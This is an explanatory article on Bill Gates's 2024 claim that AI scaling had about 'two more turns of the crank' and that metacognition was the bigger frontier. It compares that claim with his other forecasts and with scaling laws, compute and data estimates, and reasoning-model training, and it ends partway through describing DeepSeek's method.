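# Bill Gates on the limits of AI scaling and the need for machine metacognition

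## What did Gates say in 2024 about scaling and metacognition?

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in a podcast interview in June 2024 that AI developers could probably enlarge their models in the usual way about two more times. He thought the bigger frontier was what he called metacognition, which meant getting a system to plan, check its answers and judge how hard to work on a problem. People listen to Gates on this partly because of his access. He still advises Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, by the summer of 2023. He has also worked with OpenAI since 2016, according to Fortune (2023). He saw the models early but did not always predict their progress well. He told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he had been very sceptical and had not expected ChatGPT to get so good, as Axios reported in *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT*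 (2024).

### Tokens, pre-training and scaling

ChatGPT and its rivals run on language models, which read and produce text in units called tokens, each a word or part of one. Given the text so far, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation. A thousand-word essay takes well over a thousand repetitions.

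In each round, the model converts the text into numbers and performs a very large number of multiplications between them and its parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. Developers set the parameters by training. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of data, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters each time to make the correct token more likely.

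Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters, data and computation without changing the basic method. The computation needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Researchers found that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as all three increase, and they called these regularities scaling laws. The laws were useful to OpenAI. Altman told Gates that even before training the model, the company felt confident about a demonstration it had promised him, according to the transcript in *比尔·盖茨对话OpenAI Altman*, published in Chinese and English by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

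### Two more turns of the crank

The June interview was an episode of *The Next Big Idea*, Rufus Griscom's podcast. Griscom had also invited Andy Sack and Adam Brotman, who had interviewed Gates for their book *AI First*. The episode probably came out on Thursday 27 June 2024. New episodes come out on Thursdays, according to the show's listing, Next Big Idea Club's *The Next Big Idea*. Fast Company's *Why Bill Gates believes AI superintelligence will require some self-awareness*, a newsletter from the week after the US Supreme Court's Chevron ruling of Friday 28 June, placed the interview in the previous week. The lawyer Ralph Losey, in *Bill Gates on the Next ‘Big Frontier’ of Generative AI*, gives 29 June, which may be when the video version appeared.

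When Brotman asked Gates about scaling, the leading models were clustered at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship since March 2023. Some people thought progress had plateaued, as Gates himself had in an interview the previous autumn. Most of the researchers Brotman followed disagreed and expected the scaling laws to hold for at least a couple more years. Brotman asked which view Gates held, and whether worries about the technology made him hope for a plateau.

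In the transcript in Next Big Idea Club's *Bill Gates Says Superhuman AI May Be Closer Than You Think*, Gates begins by saying that the big frontier "is not so much scaling" and that there are "probably two more turns of the crank" left in it. Those turns would use video, a vast store of material beyond written text, and synthetic data, which is produced by models or programs rather than people. For example, a program can generate arithmetic problems along with their correct answers.

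Gates never said how big a turn was. Two turns would give a model trained with a hundred times as much computation as GPT-4 if each turn means a tenfold increase, or ten thousand times as much if each means a hundredfold increase. He may not have been counting computation at all. Brotman, discussing the interview afterwards with Griscom and Sack, thought the turns referred to how much more data developers could feed in, and guessed that computation had quite a few more turns to go. Losey thought they covered both data and computing power. Brotman's reading is closer to Gates's wording, since Gates named two new sources of data and did not mention chips, but the forecast is too vague to judge easily.

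Gates did not answer the second half of Brotman's question in the published transcript, which the Next Big Idea Club condensed. Probably little was cut, because Losey transcribed most of the reply word for word from the video, and his version differs from the published one mainly in how often Gates says "you know". Gates came closest to answering a few minutes later, when Sack asked whether the field was moving too fast. Gates replied that a lot of people would probably consider slowing down if anyone knew how, but that he saw no plausible mechanism for it in the incentives of individuals, companies or governments.

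Gates said that the gains from scaling would arrive and that "at the same time" developers would be changing the way models reason. He thought of scaling as the less interesting of two dimensions, and gave no date at which either would run out. His remark about two turns is easy to misread as a prediction that progress would then stop, or that metacognition would come only after scaling. Fast Company came close to the second misreading, writing that bigger training runs would bring a couple more big leaps and that "after that" researchers would have to use metacognition.

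Losey also took Gates to want "rule-based software" to supply the metacognition, but Gates spoke only of changing "the underlying reasoning algorithm". That could mean either that programmers would write the strategies by hand or that a model would learn them in training, so it would be unfair to judge his forecast against later systems as if he had specified hand-written rules.

### What he meant by metacognition

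Gates explained metacognition mostly through questions that a careful person asks before and during a piece of work, such as how important the answer is, how to check it and what external tools would help. His example was writing a paper, where a person first steps back to decide what to cover, which facts to include and what the summary should do. When Griscom followed up, Gates added knowing to work hard on certain hard problems and having a sense of confidence. By comparison, he called the strategy of the models of the day "trivial" because they generated tokens one at a time, with a constant amount of computation for each. He also found it "mind-blowing" that this worked at all.

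The term "metacognition" comes from psychology. John Flavell, a developmental psychologist at Stanford, brought it into use in the 1970s and laid out the field in a 1979 article. He described a study in which children studied a set of items until they were sure they could recall every one. The older children were usually right when they said they were ready, while the younger ones were usually wrong. The younger children had weaker memories and were also worse at judging what they remembered.

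In 1990, Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens divided metacognition into monitoring and control. They described thinking as having two levels, one that does the task and a higher one that keeps a rough model of how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the higher level, as when a student senses that they haven't understood a chapter. Control is the flow back down, as when the student decides to reread it, or to give up and ask someone.

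Gates's list contains both monitoring and control. Having a sense of confidence is monitoring, and so is checking an answer, until one acts on the result. Choosing a tool, planning a paper and putting more effort into a hard problem are control. A model can monitor itself well without using the results to control what it does. Suppose its stated confidence on a batch of questions is 70 per cent and it gets 70 per cent of them right. It is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. But if it presents all the answers in the same way and spends no more time on the doubtful ones, its calibration does not make it more accurate.

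Losey's main objection to Gates was that people could already supply the metacognition that models lacked. A skilled user can tell a model to plan first, work in steps and review its own answer, and Losey thought a model's ability to follow such directions was far from trivial. After the interview, Brotman described doing much the same. He would ask for thirty advertising taglines, then have the model rank the best five and give reasons, which worked much better than asking for one. The objection is fair about what the models of 2024 could do with help, but it also rather supports Gates's diagnosis, because in each case a person decided that the problem deserved the extra work.

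### The sudoku example

Gates used sudoku to show where generating one token after another fails. He said that a model that generates the upper left-hand number first will go wrong on any puzzle above a certain complexity. He did not work through an example, but a small one shows the difficulty. In a four-by-four sudoku, every row, column and two-by-two corner box must contain each of the digits 1 to 4 once. The example below shows a puzzle with four clues, an attempt that starts with a 2 in the top-left cell, and the correct solution.

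```
Puzzle       Starting with 2    Solution

. . 3 .      2 1 3 4            1 2 3 4
. 4 . .      3 4 1 2            3 4 1 2
. . 2 .      4 X 2 .            4 1 2 3
. 3 . .      . 3 . .            2 3 4 1
```

The top-left cell has a 3 in its row and a 4 in its box, so it seems either 1 or 2 could go there. Suppose the model writes 2. The rest of the first row must then be 1, 3, 4, and the second row comes out as 3, 4, 1, 2, all of which obeys the rules. But the column of the cell marked X already contains 1, 4 and 3, so X must be 2, and there is already a 2 right beside it. No digit fits in X because of the mistake made nine cells earlier.

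Starting with the second column would have avoided this. That column has a 4 and a 3, so its two empty cells must be 1 and 2. The lower one shares a row with a 2, so it must be 1. The upper one is therefore 2, and finally the top-left cell can only be 1.

A person with a pencil can work in this order, or guess and erase the guess after hitting a dead end. A model that prints the grid immediately can do neither. It cannot delete a token once it has written it, and it must make any deduction about the first cell within the fixed amount of computation before the first digit. That may well be enough for a puzzle this small, but a standard sudoku has 81 cells and can require a far longer chain of deductions, which is presumably the complexity Gates had in mind. The limit applies only when a model answers at once. A model that first writes out its working can try a digit and abandon it before committing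 to a grid. Reasoning models, which are trained to produce a long chain of working before they answer, began doing this within months of the interview.

### Timing, reliability and superhuman AI

Gates said the pace of progress on metacognition was hard to predict, but he expected progress "next year", meaning 2025, and a complete solution later. Later in the conversation, he compared the models of the time to a slightly crazy white-collar worker and said developers would get rid of the craziness over a period of years.

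Gates wanted metacognition to make AI more reliable. He thought systems were already getting close to extreme accuracy in confined domains, such as some mathematics and some health questions, but that open-ended work would "require general breakthroughs on metacognition". He had no doubt that the technology would reach superhuman levels. He told Sack that its fluency was in many respects already there, but its accuracy was not. On this view, the models mainly needed better self-checking to become reliable.

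Griscom wondered whether metacognition would need some kind of loop that let a system ruminate as people do. He mentioned that the physicist Max Tegmark had suggested such inner conversation may be part of what makes humans conscious. Gates agreed that consciousness might be related to metacognition, but said that nobody can measure consciousness and that digital systems were unlikely to have any equivalent. Fast Company's headline, which referred to "self-awareness", therefore went further than he did. A program can estimate its chance of being wrong and run a second check without being conscious.

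### Two earlier conversations

Gates had made the same complaint before his June interview with Griscom. Early in 2024, on the actor Dax Shepard's podcast, *Armchair Expert*, he said the model "doesn't know to check its answers". He made the point more fully on his own podcast, *Unconfuse Me*, in an episode with Altman released on 11 January 2024. They had recorded nearly all of it before OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, and added a short call after his return, so the idea was at least seven months old by June.

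In the transcript on Wallstreetcn, Gates says the basic algorithm does essentially the same thing to produce every word. He says that solving a complicated equation may take any number of steps, and that the "control logic" for reasoning may have to become much more complex. Altman agrees that models need at least some form of adaptive compute, because they use the same amount of computation on an easy token as on difficult mathematics. Gates gives the example that a model uses the same computation on the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, as on producing the word "The".

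The comparison holds for each token, but a model does more computation in total when it writes a longer answer. Developers now use the term "test-time compute" for the computation a model does while answering rather than during training. Altman proposed letting the amount vary with the difficulty of the problem, which covers one item on the list Gates would give in June, working harder on hard problems.

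A minute earlier, Altman had touched on another item. He said that if GPT-4 is asked most questions ten thousand times, one of the answers will probably be pretty good, but the model can't always identify it. Extra computation alone would not fix that, because it would produce more answers and something would still have to pick out the good one. Altman seems to have recognized this, since he called adaptive compute the minimum and said that models might need much more sophisticated things as well.

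## How does this fit with his forecasts before and after?

Between 2019 and 2026, Gates went from doubting OpenAI's approach to writing that AI has no upper limit, but he changed direction along the way. In February 2023 he saw no limit ahead, that October he thought the technology had reached one, and by June 2024 he thought scaling had about two more rounds left.

### Doubts before ChatGPT

The evidence for his earliest doubt is thin. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, recalled in 2025 that Gates had told him "you're going to burn this billion dollars" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*). Nadella first reminded his interviewers that OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time, so Gates may have doubted that Microsoft would get its money back rather than that the technology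 would work. Nadella was also recalling the remark six years later, when Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion.

In February 2023, Gates told Alex Konrad of Forbes that he had warned OpenAI's founders that language models would fall short without a more explicit way of representing knowledge and "explicit forms of symbolic logic". In a symbolic system, programmers write down facts and rules, such as "a whale is a mammal" and "every mammal breathes air", in a formal notation, and the program applies the rules to derive new facts. A language model instead stores what it has learned about whales somewhere among its parameters, where nobody can simply look it up. Gates said that plenty of other people had raised the same doubt.

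OpenAI's founders persuaded Gates that large models showed "significant emergent behavior", meaning abilities that smaller models lacked. He also credited their work on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. But he had also wanted a test, so early in the summer of 2022 he challenged Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to show him a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a college-level test that American students take in high school. When Gates was learning to program, he had written random sentence generators that put nouns and verbs into a template. He saw language models as relatives of those programs, and said that passing the exam would convince him that a model held knowledge in "a deeply abstract form". The progress he saw that summer surprised him because he had thought someone would have to invent the explicit representation first.

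This was a good way to hold a sceptical view, because he had said what would change his mind and then changed it. In the June 2024 podcast, he said a few people at OpenAI had felt that scaling would take their models across a threshold, and admitted, "I didn't predict that". He added that very few people had. According to the Next Big Idea Club transcript, he also said that the rule-based systems of earlier decades had failed to capture the richness of human thought, so he no longer had much faith in the kind of remedy he had once recommended.

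By the time he spoke to Forbes, Gates had become very optimistic. He said that models would keep getting better at helping people read and write, and that OpenAI and its competitors were "not hitting a boundary". He based this on what he had seen in the previous twelve months, which he ranked with the personal computer and the internet. He was more cautious about science, saying that AI was nowhere close to scientific invention but might be capable of it in five or ten years.

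Gates was already complaining about errors, with sudoku as his example. He told Konrad that OpenAI had to train the model to do the puzzles, and that it would get one wrong and then make the excuse that it had "mistyped". The model had no keyboard and had picked up the phrase from text written by people who type. Gates was also amazed by how confident the model had been in its wrong answers before that training. Both complaints concern the monitoring half of metacognition.

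### The plateau claim of October 2023

Eight months later, Gates told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt that there were many reasons to think GPT technology had reached a plateau. He acknowledged that "many good people" at OpenAI, including Altman, were convinced that GPT-5 would be significantly better than GPT-4. He thought generative AI had reached a ceiling, but admitted that he could be wrong. The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4* gives the fullest English account of his remarks.

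His grounds are hard to judge because The Decoder reports none of the "many reasons". It reports only one comparison, with the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which Gates called "incredible" and used as his measure of a major advance. When he spoke, nobody outside OpenAI knew when the company would start training GPT-5. He was therefore forecasting the quality of a model that might not yet have existed, against the judgement of the people who would build it.

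He was optimistic about existing systems. He expected developers to make them cheap and reliable enough within two to five years for medical uses such as developing drugs and giving health advice. He also thought it would take until sometime in the next decade to understand how the models worked. "We know the algorithm, but we don't really know how it works," he said. On this view, most of the remaining value would come from making a GPT-4-level system dependable, and a smarter one wasn't essential.

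In 2025, when users were complaining about the newly released GPT-5, the German gaming site Mein-MMO revisited the forecast in *Bill Gates stated two years ago that ChatGPT-5 will not be a revolution* and described it as proving accurate. The complaints it collected were about short answers, a duller personality and tight usage limits, which are better evidence of how OpenAI ran the product than of whether scaling had stopped working.

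### Refinement or retreat?

The podcast with Griscom came eight months after the Handelsblatt interview. The two forecasts compare as follows.

| | October 2023 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Room left for scaling | Little or none; GPT-5 not much better than GPT-4 | Probably two more rounds, using video and synthetic data |
| What needed work | Cost, errors and understanding how models work | Metacognition |
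| When reliability would come | In two to five years | Progress in 2025, a full solution some time later |
| How firmly he said it | Admitted he could be wrong | "Probably" on scaling; hard to predict the pace on metacognition |

In June, Gates retreated from his October view that the technology had reached a plateau. He now expected two more rounds of improvement and said that "we're going to get the scaling benefits". The models released in between hadn't forced him to change his mind, since the leading ones were still at about GPT-4's level, which if anything supported his October view. The new supplies of data did give him a reason to expect more, but he didn't mention his earlier forecast or explain why he had moved away from it.

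In his defense, Gates had measured GPT-5 against the advance from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which took two generations and about four years. GPT-5 could have fallen well short of that and still have been noticeably better than GPT-4. He also never said how large the turns of the crank would be, so two more with a modest gain from each would roughly fit both interviews. This is a generous reading, though. Mein-MMO quotes him as saying "We have reached a plateau", and even allowing for translation, someone who read that in October would have expected much less from scaling than someone who heard the podcast in June.

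The case that Gates refined his earlier view is much stronger on the question of what the models lacked. He had made his remark to Altman about more complex "control logic" by the middle of November 2023, at most a few weeks after the Handelsblatt interview and perhaps before it. That autumn he probably believed both that the existing method was nearing its limits and that the missing piece was control over reasoning. By June he had softened the first view and was calling the missing piece metacognition. Reliability was his main complaint throughout, and his timetables for it are compatible, since two to five years from October 2023 runs from late 2025 to late 2028.

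Gates's forecast about metacognition was safer than his earlier one about symbolic knowledge, but also harder to refute. He had said that language models would need explicit symbolic knowledge in addition to scale, and larger models then did much of what he wanted without it. A sceptic could argue that the same might happen with metacognition. But symbolic logic is a particular mechanism, which a model can do without if another mechanism gives the same results, while metacognition, as Gates used the word, is a set of things a system has to do, by whatever mechanism.

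### "No upper limit"

In his annual letter of January 2026, which Pringle (2026) reprinted in *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full*, Gates wrote that there is "no upper limit on how intelligent AIs will get" and that he believed the advances would not plateau before exceeding human levels. He offered little support for either claim. He mainly argued that others are wrong to conclude that human-level AI or humanoid robots will never happen just because people in the field predicted them too early.

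This conflicts with the October 2023 interview more than with the podcast. On the podcast, in June 2024, he had already said that AI would reach superhuman levels, and had contrasted it with earlier technologies, whose upper bounds were fairly easy to identify. His limit of two turns of the crank applied only to scaling. In the January 2026 letter, he no longer gave a number of turns. His new claim was bolder but no easier to test. No observation could show that intelligence has no upper limit. His belief that AI will pass human level without a plateau could prove wrong, but he gave no date for it.

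A little over two years after the Handelsblatt interview, just inside the time range he had given for medical uses, Gates wrote that AI could not yet provide medical advice to everyone. He said developers still had work to do on reliability and on letting doctors and nurses check and override the system.

He sounded more confident by late August, when he published a long essay on his website, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026). He argued that commentators underestimate AI partly because it still makes mistakes. He recalled that "not long ago" models couldn't solve a simple sudoku or count the Rs in "strawberry". The counting failure has a different cause from the sudoku failure, since a model receives a word as tokens rather than as individual letters. But he wrote that the reliability problem "is being fixed quickly" because researchers were creating models that "can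 check their own work and improve themselves" (this passage also appears in an abridged repost, *Guest essay*). He expected these models to be substantially better than humans at many tasks soon.

Gates used sudoku in 2024 to show what was wrong with the models, and later to explain why people who remembered such failures were misjudging the models. His original list of metacognitive abilities included checking one's own work but not self-improvement, so when he reported that models had become better at checking their work, he was describing progress he had asked for.

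Part of his new confidence came from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. In January he had written that AI made software developers at least twice as efficient. In August he told GeekWire that he had been "shocked by Claude Code" and that it wrote better code than humans. Programming is the subject he knows best, and he told the New York Times that such systems were now "in a meaningful sense better than I am". The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran that interview, as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). He counted three technological advances that had stunned him. The first was the graphical user interface, in 1980. The other two, OpenAI's 2022 demonstration of what became ChatGPT and now Claude Code, were language models doing more than he had expected. But he told Konrad in 2023 that automation of manual jobs was coming a little more slowly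 than he would have expected.

Gates grew more alarmed over the same period. In July 2023, according to Fortune, he dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity. By August 2026, he saw "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course, he said in Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*. He told the Times he was speaking out because AI had recently improved far more than he expected, and because the industry had ignored milestones it once said would call for more caution.

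He repeated the forecast in *My open letter to Congress about AI*, written to the incoming Congress. Fried (2026) covered the letter on 4 December in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*. Gates wrote that new models were making fewer mistakes as researchers improved the models' ability to check their own work. In August he had expected AI to soon be substantially better than people at "many tasks", but in December he wrote "most tasks" and added that there was "no limit to how much better it can become".

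## Was there room for only two more rounds of scaling?

The answer depends on the size of a round, which Gates never gave. OpenAI's engineers count in tenfold steps. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said that in training GPT-4.5, a model released in February 2025, the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" (quoted in *GPT 4.5*). Outsiders more often count in generations of GPT. GPT-4 used roughly 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, so two more rounds of that size would take about 5,000 times GPT-4's computation.

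### The scaling law

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results:

```
L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β
```

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from their models. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can be sure what follows "She ordered a". The term with N is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the term with D is the extra error from training on too little text.

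Both exponents are roughly a third, so ten times as many parameters cut the N term to a little under half, and ten times as much data does about the same to the D term. Each further tenfold increase roughly halves what is left of each term, so the gains shrink but never reach zero. The formula doesn't include a final round of scaling, so if there is one, it has to come from a shortage of chips, money or data.

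Data matters because adding parameters alone doesn't change the D term. A training run takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance in three ways, and each time found that parameters and data should both grow roughly as the square root of computation. A hundred times the computation calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the data. An earlier rule, published by OpenAI in 2020, called for only about three times the data for the same increase in computation.

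They tested their rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60 per cent. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that other groups have since found the same balance, although one found that it shifts towards fewer tokens per parameter when the data is better.

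### How far the text would stretch

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train and describes GPT-4 as similar. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, the square-root rule gives the following amounts of data. OpenAI has never published how much text it used, so the first row shows only the optimal amount under the rule.

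| | Operations | Data for the best balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 8.4 trillion tokens |
| After two tenfold turns | 2 × 10²⁷ | about 84 trillion tokens |
| After two turns the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 1 × 10²⁹ | about 590 trillion tokens |

In June 2024, the month of Gates's interview, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the world had about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The central estimate would be enough text to train a model with about 1,300 times GPT-4's computation, which is three tenfold turns, or a bit less than two of the larger kind. At the low end of the range, the text would run out just after the second tenfold turn.

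So "probably two more turns" was a reasonable guess about text if Gates meant GPT generations, or if he meant tenfold steps and was pessimistic about the supply. It also makes sense that he turned to video and synthetic data. Developers can't collect all public text, and a good deal of it isn't worth collecting. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) describes high-quality tokens as an emerging bottleneck. Developers who want a model that costs less to run also train a smaller one on more text than they would under the rule, which uses up the supply faster.

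The value of training a model on the same text repeatedly "decays rapidly", according to the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026). The Epoch estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for some repetition.

Video is plentiful, but it is unclear how much text it can replace. An hour of footage produces many tokens, but most are nearly identical from one frame to the next, and few would help a model with a task such as drafting a contract. Hoffmann and colleagues expected a similar trade-off between model size and data to hold for other kinds of data, but they had fitted their formula to text and code.

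Synthetic data has no obvious upper limit, but its quality is hard to ensure. When a model trains on its own unfiltered writing, the data mostly repeats its existing habits and mistakes. The method works better where the output can be checked, for example by running generated code or confirming the answer to a generated equation. This favours mathematics and programming over subjects such as history. The method also uses computation to make up for missing data, so the two resources are not fully separate.

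After the interview, Brotman guessed that computation had more rounds of scaling left than data. According to the Next Big Idea Club transcript, he added that "we'll see how much of the scaling relates to compute versus data". Under the formula, pre-training results depend on both, and extra chips help less and less once fresh data runs out. His guess was more accurate as a prediction about the industry, because developers soon found other uses for the chips.

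### How many turns developers have used

The largest training run with a published estimate produced GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It took nearly 10²⁷ operations, over 50 million times as many as GPT-1 in 2018, according to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026), which reports a New York Times graphic based on Epoch AI's estimates. Before Astra, the largest run Epoch AI knew of was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

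Astra therefore used nearly 50 times as much computation as GPT-4. That is about 1.7 turns if a turn is a tenfold increase, or slightly less than one if a turn is as large as the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Because the figure for GPT-4 is uncertain, the tenfold count could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2. More than two years after the interview, developers have probably not finished two turns by either definition, and nobody has yet been able to test whether a third works.

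Both rounds may soon be complete. Brockman said Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that the company already plans to bring 400,000 online. A run with four times Astra's computation would complete the second tenfold round and start on a third. By the square-root rule, it would need about 120 trillion tokens, which is well within Epoch's central estimate of the stock of text but above its low estimate.

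The second turn of the larger kind is much further off, since it needs about 100 times Astra's computation. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take roughly three years. The computation used to train OpenAI's flagships grew more slowly, by about threefold a year from GPT-4 to Astra, and at that rate the same increase would take over four years.

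Even threefold growth may be hard to keep up. New AI computing capacity has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, so training runs that grow faster take a rising share of the world's new chips. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI thinks runs could stop getting longer, which would slow the overall trend after 2027 unless developers compensate with more chips.

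### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a public test of one tenfold round of scaling. OpenAI gave it about ten times GPT-4's pre-training computation and did not train it to reason at length. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* compares it with a trend drawn from eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months of each other in 2024. Because the releases were so close together, the differences between the models should come mostly from scale. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted for its extra computation.

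This is decent evidence that the round of scaling worked, though it probably overstates the effect of scale a little. GPT-4.5 came out nearly two years after GPT-4, and OpenAI must have improved its data and methods in that time, which would raise the score of a model of any size.

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, but cost much more to use. According to OpenAI's launch figures, GPT-4.5 correctly answered 71 per cent of the questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 54 per cent for GPT-4o. On a high-school mathematics competition it scored 37 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI had released a month earlier, scored 80 per cent on the science test and 87 per cent on the mathematics. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's input as for GPT-4o's, and ten times as much for its output.

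Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, and that the company would have seen this as "a big disaster". A model can perform exactly as the scaling curve predicts and still be a poor product if a competitor has found a cheaper way to improve.

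OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That would be less than ten times as much as GPT-4 used, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The estimate covers only the final training run. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5 did.

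GPT-5 was still far better than GPT-4. On the hardest part of GPQA, where guessing gets 25 per cent, GPT-4 scored just under 40 per cent in 2023 and GPT-5 scored about 86 per cent. Epoch AI compared the two generations on several benchmarks and judged GPT-5 a major leap over GPT-4, as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.

Gates's forecast in Handelsblatt that GPT-5 would not be much better than GPT-4 was therefore wrong. Many people thought it was right in August 2025 because they were comparing GPT-5 with models released a few months earlier. *GPT-5*, a review from the time, reports that experienced testers generally agreed the model was an incremental improvement. The mathematician Daniel Litt did not find it noticeably better at mathematical work. These were fair judgements of the new release, but Gates's forecast compared GPT-5 with GPT-4.

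Gates can claim some credit for the reasoning behind his forecast. He doubted that OpenAI could repeat the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4 with the same method, and OpenAI didn't try to with GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably meant to be GPT-5. If OpenAI had released it under that name, his forecast would have looked better, though it was still well ahead of the original GPT-4.

### The dispute over pre-training

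The best-known argument that pre-training would reach a limit came from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024. At the NeurIPS conference that December, he said that pre-training as people knew it would end. He argued that chips and data centers keep improving but there is only one internet, and he compared its data to a fossil fuel. The possible replacements he listed included synthetic data and more computation when a model answers, which overlaps a good deal with what Gates had said in June.

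Developers have since insisted that larger pre-training improves models. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project and one of Hoffmann's co-authors, said in November 2025 that the jump from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as big as any his team had seen, and that there were no walls in sight. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credited the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Both companies were promoting a new model, and neither said how much of the improvement came from pre-training.

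OpenAI's spending is better evidence than its announcements. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that the drop in run size with GPT-5 was temporary. Reasoning training had started so small that a developer could multiply it many times without adding much to the total cost. Once it became a large part of the budget, further growth would mean larger runs again, so GPT-6 would probably use more computation than GPT-4.5. Astra used about five times as much. This doesn't settle how much went into pre-training, but OpenAI would hardly have listed pre-training among its big bets if it thought scaling it further wouldn't work.

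The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Sutskever was right that the supply of human text is finite, but on Epoch's central estimate, developers can still increase training computation more than tenfold before they exhaust it. Even if OpenAI had spent all of Astra's computation on pre-training, it would have needed about 60 trillion tokens under the square-root rule, a fifth of the estimated stock.

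### Dividing the credit between scale and reasoning

Models have kept improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, beating the previous best of 169 by GPT-6 Astra. Scores have risen faster since developers introduced reasoning models in late 2024, and Fable 5.2 scored above even that faster trend, as Bogaart and colleagues reported.

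A model that trails another by a few points on the index can still lead it in a particular area. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee had earlier calculated an overall score of 166 for Astra, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind Astra overall but three points ahead on software.

The index also can't show whether scale or reasoning training produced a gain, because it measures only finished models. Between releases, a developer may enlarge the pre-training run, extend the reasoning training, clean the data and let the model work longer on each question. The score reflects the combined effect of these and any other changes.

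Separating the effect of model size from that of reasoning training would require comparing a small and a large model, each with and without the same reasoning training. GPT-4.5 was roughly the large model without it and o3-mini a small one with it, but OpenAI never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5. Even with all four models, the two effects might not be fully separable. If reasoning training helps a large model more than a small one, part of the gain comes from the combination, and there is no correct way to divide that part between size and training.

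Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training computation. On a logarithmic scale, that is about half of a tenfold round of scaling, too little to explain the faster progress after late 2024. Much of that speed-up probably came from reasoning training and other improvements in method.

Epoch also estimated that reasoning training let developers match a given level of performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training computation. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the training that follows could get the same results by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million afterward. The estimate rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark, but it would make reasoning training equivalent to about one tenfold round of scaling.

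## Did reasoning models supply the metacognition he described?

Reasoning models supplied much of the control that Gates wanted and less of the monitoring. Current models plan, check their work, use tools and work longer on hard problems, but they are still poor at judging how likely they are to be right. OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024, less than three months after the podcast.

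### How the training works

Reasoning training starts from a language model that has finished pre-training. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics or coding tasks with tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, writing out its working and then an answer. A program marks the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The cycle repeats with new problems.

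The Chinese developer DeepSeek published its method in January 2025 with its model R1. The method scores each attempt against the others on the same problem:

```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)
```

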